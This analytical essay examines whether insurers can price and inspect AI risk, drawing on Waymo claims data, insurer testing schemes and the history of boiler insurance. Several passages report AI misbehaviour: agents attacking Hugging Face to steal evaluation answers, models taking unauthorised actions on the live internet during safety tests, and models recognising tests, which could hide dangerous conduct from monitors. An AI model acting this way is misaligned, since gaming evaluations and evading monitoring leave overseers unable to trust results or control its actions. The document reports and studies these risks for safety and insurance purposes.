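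The claims evidence is also out of date. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on how to price cover for a fleet that moves into new conditions, still cites the study of 25.3 million miles. Waymo says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or about 185 instead of 1,026. This sample is much larger, but Waymo did the analysis itself and counted crashes regardless of who caused them.

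### Why claims can beat crash reports

Directly comparing crash reports for driverless cars and human drivers would make driverless cars look much more dangerous than they are. Federal rules required driverless car companies to report almost any contact until regulators raised the threshold in June 2025, while human drivers did not tell the police about more than half of American crashes in 2019. Liability claims put a dollar figure on the harm, and their threshold is more similar for the two groups because in both cases someone wants money from the party they blame.

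Blame matters here because other drivers often run into Waymo's cars. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 64 driverless Waymo crashes that seemed serious enough to report to the police. They judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in five and possibly in five more.

But Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims were "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay some of them for reasons other than responsibility. The cars' cameras could also distort the comparison by helping Waymo defeat claims that a human driver would have had to settle. That would lower Waymo's claim rate without preventing a crash, much like the legal defence work that worries Trout.

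Claims also take time to arrive and settle. Both injury claims in the 2024 study were still open when Waymo published the results. If three more had arrived later, the reduction in injury claims would have fallen from 92% to 81%.

The human benchmark depends on Swiss Re's estimate of how far people drove, which, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), may be inaccurate in the first study. If the 2024 study had the same problem and people had driven twice as far as estimated, the human claim rate would be half the reported rate, and Waymo's reduction in property-damage claims would be 77% instead of 88%. The difference would disappear only if people had driven more than eight times as far as estimated.

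### An independent check on crashes

Nobody outside Waymo and Swiss Re seems to have repeated the claims comparison. But Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurer-funded body that crash-tests new cars, have studied the same question using crash reports. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Their answer was "yes" or "possibly" for only 22% of the crashes.

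Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, partly because nearly half the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside to hurt.

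The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that figure is based on two crashes. An insurer that used the four-city average could badly misprice coverage for a fleet that operated in one of them.

This check is only partly independent because it uses Waymo's own mileage figures. Other operators publish little or no mileage, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that such comparisons have to leave them out. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes worth reporting to the police, but had no mileage from which to calculate a rate. A company with a good record has more reason to publish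 its mileage, so Waymo's results may make the industry look safer than it is. IIHS president David Harkey qualified his conclusion in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### How many miles would show fewer deaths?

Deaths are too rare for any of these studies to measure. About 1.1 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death (3 ÷ (1.1 ÷ 100 million)) before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was no higher than that.

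Waymo has now driven that far. Its city figures add up to about 221 million miles by the end of March 2026. The fleet covered roughly 50 million more in the next three months, so it must have passed 273 million in July. But that distance is enough only if nobody died along the way. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. If that death counts, the distance needed rises to about 431 million miles. A second death would raise it to 572 million.

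Waymo did nothing to cause that crash, so a study of liability claims would probably leave it out. The national death rate includes everyone killed, whoever was responsible, so a fair comparison has to count every death in crashes involving Waymo.

The number of miles needed also depends on the benchmark. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is twice the national death rate, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver. Against that benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo had no reported fatal crashes in its 50 million miles to the end of 2024, but a fleet as dangerous as those human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record.

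All these distances hold only if the past miles are a good guide to how the current cars perform. Waymo has changed its software many times, is testing a new vehicle and plans to open in cities with different weather and traffic. Miles driven in Phoenix are useful evidence about Denver, but an insurer should not count every one as equal to a mile driven in snow.

### Driver assistance and Tesla

Insurers have been much less impressed by partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road. Most of the evidence comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS that collects claims data from insurers covering 85% of America's private passenger vehicles.

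HLDI compared insurance claims for cars of the same model with and without particular features. Nissan Rogues that warned of collisions and braked automatically had 8% fewer liability claims for property damage. Nissan's partial automation system brought no further reduction. BMWs and Minis with warnings and automatic braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, had 25% fewer. BMW's partial automation added no statistically significant benefit.

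HLDI couldn't tell whether a driver had switched the system on before a crash, or what kind of road the car was on, so Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked at police-reported crashes in 17 states (IIHS, 2024). Rogues with Nissan's system had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 54% fewer for those that had only warnings, automatic braking and adaptive cruise control. The system's apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where partial automation does little, so the system may not explain all of it. Headlights probably explain part of the difference, because the benefit was greatest in the dark and the cars with Nissan's system were more likely to have good headlights.

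Results for Tesla's systems are similar. In 2018 HLDI compared claims for Model S cars that had Tesla's first set of sensors with claims for older ones that had none, before and after Tesla turned on Autopilot, its partial automation system. CollisionWeek reported that the crash-avoidance features as a group reduced claims for injuries to other people and damage to their property. Autopilot itself reduced only collision claims, which pay for damage to the Tesla. Tesla's software has changed greatly since then, so the study is weak evidence about the current version.

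Other figures on Autopilot have been weaker. After a driver died using it in 2016, Tesla said that Autopilot had covered 130 million miles before its first fatal crash, compared with one death every 94 million miles nationally. The rule of three shows that 130 million miles could not rule out a death rate twice the national average. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes* (2017) called Tesla's statistic flimsy, noting that Tesla recommended Autopilot only for highways. It preferred a new government finding that crashes severe enough to set off airbags had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla added automatic steering. But Quality Control Systems Corporation's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) repeated the government's analysis and found that its conclusion was not well-founded.

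Insurers responded to partial automation by rating its safeguards, such as whether a car notices that its driver has stopped watching the road. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated 11 of 14 systems "poor", and Cyprus Mail (2024) reported that these included Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. This is a familiar form of insurer-led safety governance. The ratings identify specific faults for carmakers to fix, whereas the Swiss Re studies only measure how safe a car already is.

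### One driver in thousands of cars

Driverless taxis meet most of the conditions that helped Hartford's inspectors. Crashes are frequent, hard to hide and nearly always accidental, and each usually harms only a few people. One company runs the cars, controls the software and keeps the recordings, so it is fairly easy to see whom to charge.

Insurers are also starting to do more than pay claims. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) describes an agreement that includes fleet insurance, product liability insurance and safety research. Allianz has its own accident researchers, and Cash Online's *Autonome Robotaxis* reports that the two companies plan to publish joint findings once they have enough data. It is too early to know whether Allianz will change how the cars drive. Waymo built its American record before the agreement, so Allianz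 can't take credit for it.

Automated driving weakens one condition, the independence of accidents. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but Waymo's cars share software, so a fault in one car may be in all of them. In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup at an odd angle. A Waymo wrongly predicted the pickup's path and hit it, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup for the same reason. Waymo corrected the software and recalled 444 cars. More recalls have followed, and CBT News mentions "a string of recent recalls" in 2026.

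The damage in Phoenix was minor because few cars encounter a badly towed pickup. A faulty brake update could cause many crashes on the same day. Past claims would give an insurer little warning, because they would look like separate accidents until then. But Waymo can repair or ground its whole fleet at once, whereas Hartford had to persuade boiler owners one at a time.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

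The method behind the Swiss Re studies should work for other AI systems that do a single job for which people already carry liability insurance. A malpractice insurer, for example, knows how often patients bring claims against radiologists. If a company selling X-ray-reading software published the number of scans the software had read, the insurer could compare the software's claim rate with the radiologists' rate. The insurer would need to match the scans by difficulty, as Swiss Re matched zip codes, and would want someone other than the seller to check the result.

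General-purpose models have no measure of use comparable to miles driven. A million requests might be mostly homework questions or mostly instructions to agents that can delete a company's records, and the expected losses would be very different. Waymo also decides which streets its cars use, while a frontier developer has much less control over what its customers connect a model to. An insurer could still calculate a claim rate for a single narrow use, such as customer-service chatbots that can issue refunds, if deployers recorded usage.

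The driver-assistance studies may be a better guide to most business uses of AI, in which an employee supervises the system. Cicchino had police crash reports from 17 states but couldn't cleanly separate the effect of Nissan's partial automation from that of better headlights, partly because she couldn't tell whether the automation was on. Insurers covering AI agents will have the same problem unless their customers log what the agent did and what the employee approved.

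Claims will help least with catastrophes. Waymo needed about 270 million miles to approach a useful answer about deaths, even though someone dies on American roads about once every 91 million miles driven and the human death rate is well known. For a disaster that a general-purpose model has never caused, insurers have no human rate to compare with and no agreed way to count the occasions when it could have happened.

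## Can an insurer inspect an AI system?

An insurer with too few claims to count can still look for the danger itself. Hartford's inspectors could condemn a boiler that had never exploded, because thin plates, cracks and stuck safety valves made an explosion likelier for reasons engineers understood. For a plain steel cylinder the relation is simple:

bursting pressure = strength of the steel × plate thickness ÷ radius

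A boiler with a radius of 30 inches and plate 0.4 inches thick, made of steel that tears at 60,000 pounds per square inch, bursts at 800 pounds per square inch. If corrosion thins the plate by a quarter, the boiler bursts at 600. Riveted seams lower both figures, but an inspector who measured the plate could still tell the owner how much strength the boiler had lost.

The water test filled a boiler with cold water and raised the pressure above its working level. A boiler that holds at 150 pounds will almost certainly hold at 100 the same day, because both pressures strain the same plates in the same way. Cold water stores little energy, so a boiler that failed the test usually leaked instead of exploding. The test missed some faults, so inspectors still crawled inside.

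Boilers also changed slowly enough for regular inspections to catch most faults, and an inspection cost little compared with a mill. AI models have one advantage over boilers, in that every copy of a model is identical, as with a mass-produced lamp, but they are otherwise much harder to inspect.

### What can each kind of test show?

A language model consists of billions of numbers. Its developer can read all of them, but nobody can calculate from them how likely the model is to delete a customer's database. Testers therefore mostly watch what the model does.

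In a capability evaluation, evaluators give the model tasks and record which ones it completes. OpenAI had outside groups test GPT-5's ability to work independently for long periods, plan laboratory experiments, and hack, among other things. A success proves that the model can do the task, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. A failure is weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, because it might have succeeded with better instructions or tools.

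Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, for instance by hiding instructions in an email that an agent will read. A successful attack exposes a particular fault, much as a boiler inspection might expose a stuck valve, and the developer can then try to fix it. If every attack fails, the insurer still doesn't know whether other attacks would succeed.

Interpretability research studies the calculations inside a model, so it is the closest equivalent to inspecting the inside of a boiler. It might reveal that a model's calculations serve a goal that doesn't appear in its answers. A boiler inspector who found a thin plate could calculate a new safe pressure, but no one can yet calculate a similar limit for a model from a suspicious pattern inside it.

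A process audit checks who at the company may change the model, whether monitoring software covers every agent, and how staff respond to its alarms. Hartford's inspectors did some of this too, and got two drunk engineers dismissed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on such procedures as much as on the model. An audit can establish that a safeguard exists and that people use it, but it usually takes red teaming to find out whether the safeguard is strong enough.

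### Is there a test above working load?

The water test gave a margin of safety because a boiler that passed under a heavier load would also pass under a lighter one. AI testing has no agreed equivalent, though a few methods come close.

The closest thing to an inspection is to test a model's dangerous abilities with more help than a user would have. Testers give it extra time, better tools and expert guidance, and switch off its safeguards. If it still can't carry out a cyberattack, an ordinary user with less help probably can't get it to do so either. This reasoning worked well for weak models. Once a model succeeds, the test no longer supports that conclusion, and the developer has to rely on the safeguards that were switched off for the test. The test also assumes that the model performed as well as it could and that nobody will invent better tools next year.

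Overload testing can also do damage. OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards for the July test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The report also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found models taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. Boiler inspectors used cold water to make a failed test harmless, but AI testers rely on a simulation that a capable model may escape.

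Another possible test is to attack a system harder than real users would, but attacks can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. A model may resist an elaborate trick and fail against a simple one that nobody tested. An agent that resists every attack may still delete the wrong file by accident.

Testers can also run far more cases than the system will handle in a year. This gives a safety margin against frequent errors if the test cases resemble those in actual use.

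### How do insurers test AI now?

The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI since 2018 and now sells the cover as aiSure. The company's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-step assessment. Staff first examine how the customer builds, monitors and updates the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. They then use the model's past results to estimate how often it will fall short. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation by one of the company's underwriters, adds that they look at stress tests and at how performance varies over time and between groups of cases.

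The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the model does worse. The premium depends on the model's quality and stability. In an example from Munich Re, a bank wants to replace its property valuers with a model, and the policy covers losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made.

Suppose the bank's model misvalued 500 of the last 10,000 properties, an error rate of 5%, and the policy pays for errors above 6%. If nothing changes, the chance that the error rate will exceed 6% over the next 10,000 valuations is less than one in a thousand. Nearly all the risk comes from changes, such as a fall in house prices unlike any in the model's training data. If such a fall raised the error rate to 7%, the insurer would pay for the 100 errors above the 6% threshold, or $500,000 at $5,000 each. A 5% yearly chance of such a fall adds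 $25,000 to expected claims, but the insurer can't estimate that chance from the model's past results. Notes to an episode of Data Science Conversations about Munich Re's work list this kind of drift among the main difficulties.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) relies more on simulated attacks. It certifies AI agents against its own standard, and certification lets the vendor buy insurance. Before the first such policy, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, put its agents through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, modelled on documented failures such as invented facts and leaked data.

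ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that its agents were robust, but doesn't say how many tests the agents failed. If they failed none of the 5,835, the rule of three would put their failure rate on tests of that kind below about one in 1,900, with 95% confidence. If the tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417, enough only to put its failure rate below about one in 140. A busy call centre could handle 140 calls in a morning. Most callers aren't attackers, so the failure rate on real calls may be much lower, but the tests alone can't show how much lower.

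The insurer also has to turn test results into a price. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's AIUC interview, *Underwriting Superintelligence*, say that red-teaming data helps insurers price risks that have little claims history. That is plausible for comparing two agents, since one that leaks data in 2% of tests is probably a worse risk than one that leaks it in 0.1%. But to set a premium in dollars, the insurer also needs to know how many real losses to expect for each failed test, which raises the problem of near misses again.

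In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while the vendor chooses its auditor and which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this to the way credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they lose money if a certified agent fails. Weil gives the same reason for trusting the early Underwriters Laboratories, and it is a good one to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself. But the Lloyd's of London market backs AIUC, so other insurers presumably carry much of the risk.

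Armilla, which also has backers at Lloyd's, sells cover of up to $25 million for AI that underperforms or invents facts. AIUC and Munich Re offer up to $50 million. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulations that estimate how likely errors are, which amounts to an audit of the technology. Other insurers use questionnaires closer to those for cyber insurance. According to CSIS, Beazley's underwriters, for example, ask a set list of questions about how a customer governs its AI.

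In 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff expected that most insurers would lack the technical staff to audit AI systems and would face the same pressure for light checks as in cyber insurance. Specialist insurers have better methods, but these suit limited kinds of loss. Munich Re describes its cover as suited to frequent errors that cause fairly small losses. Even AIUC's founders concede, in Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, that good risk models for frontier AI are still missing.

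### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a boiler, a language model sometimes behaves differently when it is being inspected. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in about 13% of automated tests, according to G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*. A model that suspects a test may follow its rules more strictly, so testers may underestimate the harm it could do. Anthropic took the finding as an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic, though it still judged the model safer than its predecessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes later joint work with OpenAI, which showed that awareness of being tested changes how models behave.

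For ordinary errors, recognition at that rate would matter little. If a model fails 1% of real tasks, recognises 13% of tests and never fails those, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.87%. But recognition may be more common in the tests that matter most. A capable model may recognise a staged chance to steal a password or disable a monitor because such chances are unusual. If it recognises nearly all such tests, the measured failure rate will be close to zero whatever the real rate is, and running more of them won't correct the error. Testers can also miss recognition that the model doesn't mention.

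Knowing about a test can make behaviour worse, too. Hugging Face concluded that the agents that attacked it in July were trying to cheat their evaluation by stealing the answers, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. An agent with no test to pass might have had no reason to break in. An insurer therefore can't just add a safety margin to test results, because it doesn't know whether they overstate or understate the risk.

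An insurer can assess everyday errors from records of real work, as Munich Re does, but those records can't reveal dangerous behaviour that arises only in situations the model has not yet encountered.

### When the system changes after the inspection

AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, which is how often Hartford's inspectors usually visited. A boiler plate loses only a little thickness in three months, but a company can replace its agent's model in an afternoon. If a vendor changes the model, instructions or tools once a month, an agent tested quarterly runs in an untested form about two-thirds of the time.

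A small change to an AI system can greatly affect how much harm it can do. An agent that can read a customer's account may do little harm when it misunderstands a request, but it can lose the customer's money once it has a payment tool. Zeltser advises buyers to check which model versions, tools and data an audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

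Many deployers also build on a platform that someone else has inspected. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to AIUC certification. Each customer must still show that its own instructions and connections are safe. The developer of the underlying model may also change it.

Retesting could also miss a rise in the cost of each failure, so an agent that fails as many tests as it did last year could still be a much worse risk. According to the abstract of AIUC's 2026 report, on GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* page, agents' abilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability, so incidents are becoming more severe.

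This obstacle is the easiest of the three to overcome, because software can keep an exact record of its own changes, whereas a boiler insurer could not have known exactly when a plate became too thin. An insurer could require notice whenever a customer changes the model or adds a tool, rerun the tests automatically, and suspend cover for the new version until it passes. The arrangement would work only if customers accepted it, and cyber insurers' customers resisted requirements much less demanding than these.

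### Who gets to see inside?

Most insurers have little access to the models behind the products they cover. Anthropic, for example, restricts access to its Mythos model because it is so good at finding software flaws. CSIS cites an analysis by the broker Gallagher Re that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk." AXA XL deals with this lack of access by limiting its generative AI cover to companies that develop or deploy their own models, excluding businesses that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an insurer can check how the covered companies built and tested a model, but businesses that use a service can't inspect the model any more than the insurer can.

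Outside researchers have had more access than insurers, but until recently they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues that this is too late because some of the worst failures may occur while a developer is using a model internally. The Hugging Face attack was one such failure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning that the models write out before they answer. The developers kept the right to approve which private information METR could publish.

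In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control," but The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its talks, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

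Agreements followed within six weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe most of the arrangements below. The length of Transluce's stay at OpenAI comes from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
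| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Model evaluations and simulated attacks | Early stage, with more limited access |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months |
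| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and its monitoring | Access agreed for each assessment |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. METR still can't see customer data, the model's architecture or legally privileged information.

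OpenAI's terms are tighter. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, and no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. That conclusion is right, since few employees need permission to talk to their colleagues. OpenAI says that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

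None of these evaluators works for an insurer. An underwriter could read their public reports, and might refuse cover to a developer whose evaluators found many gaps in its monitoring. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around specific safety claims by the developer, which would suit insurance. If a developer claims that it monitors every internal agent and an evaluator confirms it, an insurer could make continued monitoring a condition of the policy. But the legal files that METR can't see may hold the incidents that a liability insurer most needs to know about.

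Evaluators also have different incentives from Hartford's inspectors, whose employer paid when a boiler they had passed blew up. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. That removes one reason to be lenient, but an evaluator that misses a fault loses only its reputation. Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays for its work and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

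The premium on a large policy for a frontier developer could cover the cost of an inspection. If each evaluator costs $300,000 a year, six of them for four months cost $600,000. That is 60% of a $1 million premium on a $50 million policy, a smaller share than Hartford spent on inspections and finding customers. The $5,000 a shop pays to insure its chatbot wouldn't cover a similar inspection. Its insurer would have to use the results of someone else's inspection of the model and test the shop's own additions cheaply.

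### What a million copies can settle

AI systems are in one way easier to inspect than boilers, because a tester can copy one exactly and run it a million times without destroying anything. If a million varied and realistic cases produce no failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below three in a million, with about 95% confidence. A tester can also replay an incident from just before it went wrong, add a safeguard, and measure how often the safeguard would have helped, whereas Hartford's investigators had to work from iron fragments and survivors' memories.

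An insurer can mostly inspect an AI system for frequent errors if the system does a narrow job. The owner of a system that reads invoices or values houses already has records of thousands of similar cases, and someone can check the system's answers. The insurer can draw new tests from recent work, so it will notice when the work changes. It can measure the error rate better than Hartford could ever measure the risk of a boiler, and it can lower the premium of a customer who reduces that rate.

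Agents that do varied work are harder to test. An insurer could run an agent 1,000 times in each of 1,000 situations and still learn little about a situation it didn't test. Someone also has to decide which of those million runs went wrong. If the agent does something harmful once in 100,000 runs, there will be about ten such cases. If a second model checks the results and wrongly flags one run in 1,000, any harmful runs that it catches will be mixed in with about 1,000 false alarms. People can review all the flagged runs, but they won't see the harmful ones that the checker missed. Testing on this scale should still find many faults before customers do, so insurers can use it to set conditions of cover even where they can't use it to set an exact price.

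Testing is least useful for assessing the risk of deliberate attacks and catastrophes. An attacker looks for cases the testers left out, so the share of tests passed is a poor guide to the chance of a break-in. A catastrophe might result from behaviour that a model would avoid when its situation looked like a test, or from several systems failing together in conditions that no simulation reproduces. Testers can make their simulations harder to recognise by adding real websites and working passwords, but then a failed test can harm real people.

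## Is there a code of safe AI practice that insurers could require?

An insurer that can't price an AI system exactly can still make precautions a condition of cover, but it has to know which ones to require. Boiler insurers could look up precautions for boilers in the national code that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 1915. *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916), draft state rules from the Industrial Accident Commission of the State of California, includes the code's full text.

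### What a mature code contains

Much of the code deals with strength. It added two terms to the formula for the bursting pressure of a plain steel cylinder:

maximum working pressure = (strength of the steel × plate thickness × joint efficiency) ÷ (radius × safety factor)

Joint efficiency is the strength of a riveted seam as a share of the strength of solid plate. The safety factor is how many times its working pressure a boiler must be able to withstand. The code set it at 5 for new boilers.

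Take a boiler 72 inches in diameter, with plate 0.375 inches thick, steel that tears at 55,000 pounds per square inch, and seams 80% as strong as the plate. The most it may carry is

(55,000 × 0.375 × 0.8) ÷ (36 × 5) = about 92 pounds per square inch

The boiler's calculated bursting pressure is 458 psi. To run it at 110 psi, an owner would need plate 0.45 inches thick. The safety margin allows for whatever nobody has measured. If corrosion later took a quarter of the boiler's strength, it would still be nearly four times as strong as necessary. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Maximum allowable working pressure for steel boilers* (2025) still applies this formula, with different safety factors, to boilers installed before July 1983.

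The calculation was useless if the steel was bad, so the steelmaker had to test strips from every plate. The steelmaker pulled one strip until it broke, bent another double while cold, and bent a third after heating it red-hot and quenching it in water. It then stamped its name and the strength of the steel on the plate, where an inspector could read them on the finished boiler. The builder filled the boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, then marked it with ASME's symbol, a serial number and the builder's name.

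California's draft let an insurer's inspection replace the state's yearly one if the inspector had passed a state examination. The insurer also had to report every boiler it refused to cover, with its reasons, so an owner could no longer hide that Hartford had turned him down.

The first electrical rules were much shorter. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"* called for wires with 50% more conductivity than the lamps were calculated to need, a safety factor of 1.5. It also required two coats of insulation and minimum spacing.

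### How long the codes took

Fire insurers wrote those rules quickly because they were already losing money. In May 1881, Thomas Edison had assured the same New York board that his lighting was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of the year, according to *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*.

Other groups wrote their own rules, and by 1895 the country had five conflicting codes. Mike Holt Enterprises' *Joint Conference of Electrical, Insurance and Allied Interests* records the March 1896 meeting held to replace them. William Merrill, the founder of Underwriters Laboratories, attended for the fire insurers. The organisers sent a draft to more than 1,200 reviewers, and the insurers then adopted the result in place of their own rules, according to PASS National. It became the National Electrical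 Code of 1897, sixteen years after the New York rules. NEMA's *The 1920 National Electrical Code* (2019) describes a committee finishing the 13th edition in 1920, so revisions came about every two years.

Boiler standards took far longer to develop. Hartford began insuring boilers in 1866 but did not produce its "Hartford Standards" until 1888, according to Brennan's timeline in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. The boilermakers' association adopted them a year later. No state had yet made such rules law, though more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the ten years after ASME's founding in 1880, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

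On 10 March 1905 an old backup boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Insurers had inspected and covered that boiler since it was built in 1891. A Hartford manager blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover", according to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015).

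The boiler had split along a lap seam, where the edge of one plate overlaps the next. A shell built this way isn't quite round, so steam pressure flexes the plate at the seam, and a crack can grow where the overlap hides it. Engineers knew of the danger by 1897, when *American Machinist* published an article about it that Farm Collector has reprinted. Because inspectors couldn't reliably find the cracks, the ASME code banned lap seams along the length of any new boiler more than 36 inches across.

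Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 despite manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference", and a five-man board wrote the rules. ASME appointed its own committee in 1911, with an insurance engineer among its members. The first edition of ASME's code had 114 pages. By 2001 the code had more than 16,000, and 49 states had put parts of it into law, according to ASME.

The national code therefore came 49 years after the first Hartford policy, and insurers had a usable standard for more than half of that time. The Brockton explosion made legislators willing to impose rules on owners and builders whom the insurers had not persuaded, though engineers learned little from it.

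### What exists for AI

AI has no shortage of published guidance in late 2026. The table lists the documents an insurer would be most likely to consider.

| Document | What it asks for | Process or measurable result? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST | Companies identify, measure and manage their own risks | Process, with no certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard | Policies, assigned responsibilities and internal audits for AI | Process, with a certificate |
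| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models assess severe risks and decide what level is acceptable | Mostly process |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | Tests for dangerous abilities, and stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold | A measurable trigger that the developer chooses |
| Safety cases | A written argument, with evidence, that one system is safe enough for one use | A claimed result, with no common pass mark |
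| AIUC-1 | More than 50 controls for AI agents, with technical tests every quarter | A mixture |

Most of these govern how a company makes decisions. As *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out, ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the management system and doesn't examine how an agent behaves. In principle, a company could hold the certificate while its agent had permission to delete every customer's records, if somebody had assessed and accepted the risk. The boiler code would have ruled out a plate that was too thin, whatever the paperwork. But process rules do help against neglect, which was most of what Hartford's inspectors found.

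The EU's code is voluntary, and a company that signs it still writes its own safety framework. The EU also asked European standards bodies to deliver detailed technical standards by April 2025 for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. They missed the deadline, which is one reason the EU postponed its rules for those uses.

A safety case is closer to what a boiler engineer did when he wrote down his measurements and showed that the pressure was safe. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. An underwriter could check the argument in a safety case one step at a time. For a frontier model, though, there is no agreed method for establishing some of the steps. For example, a developer might argue that its monitoring would catch a model that tried to steal a password. The underwriter would have to judge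 how often the monitoring fails when a model is trying to avoid it.

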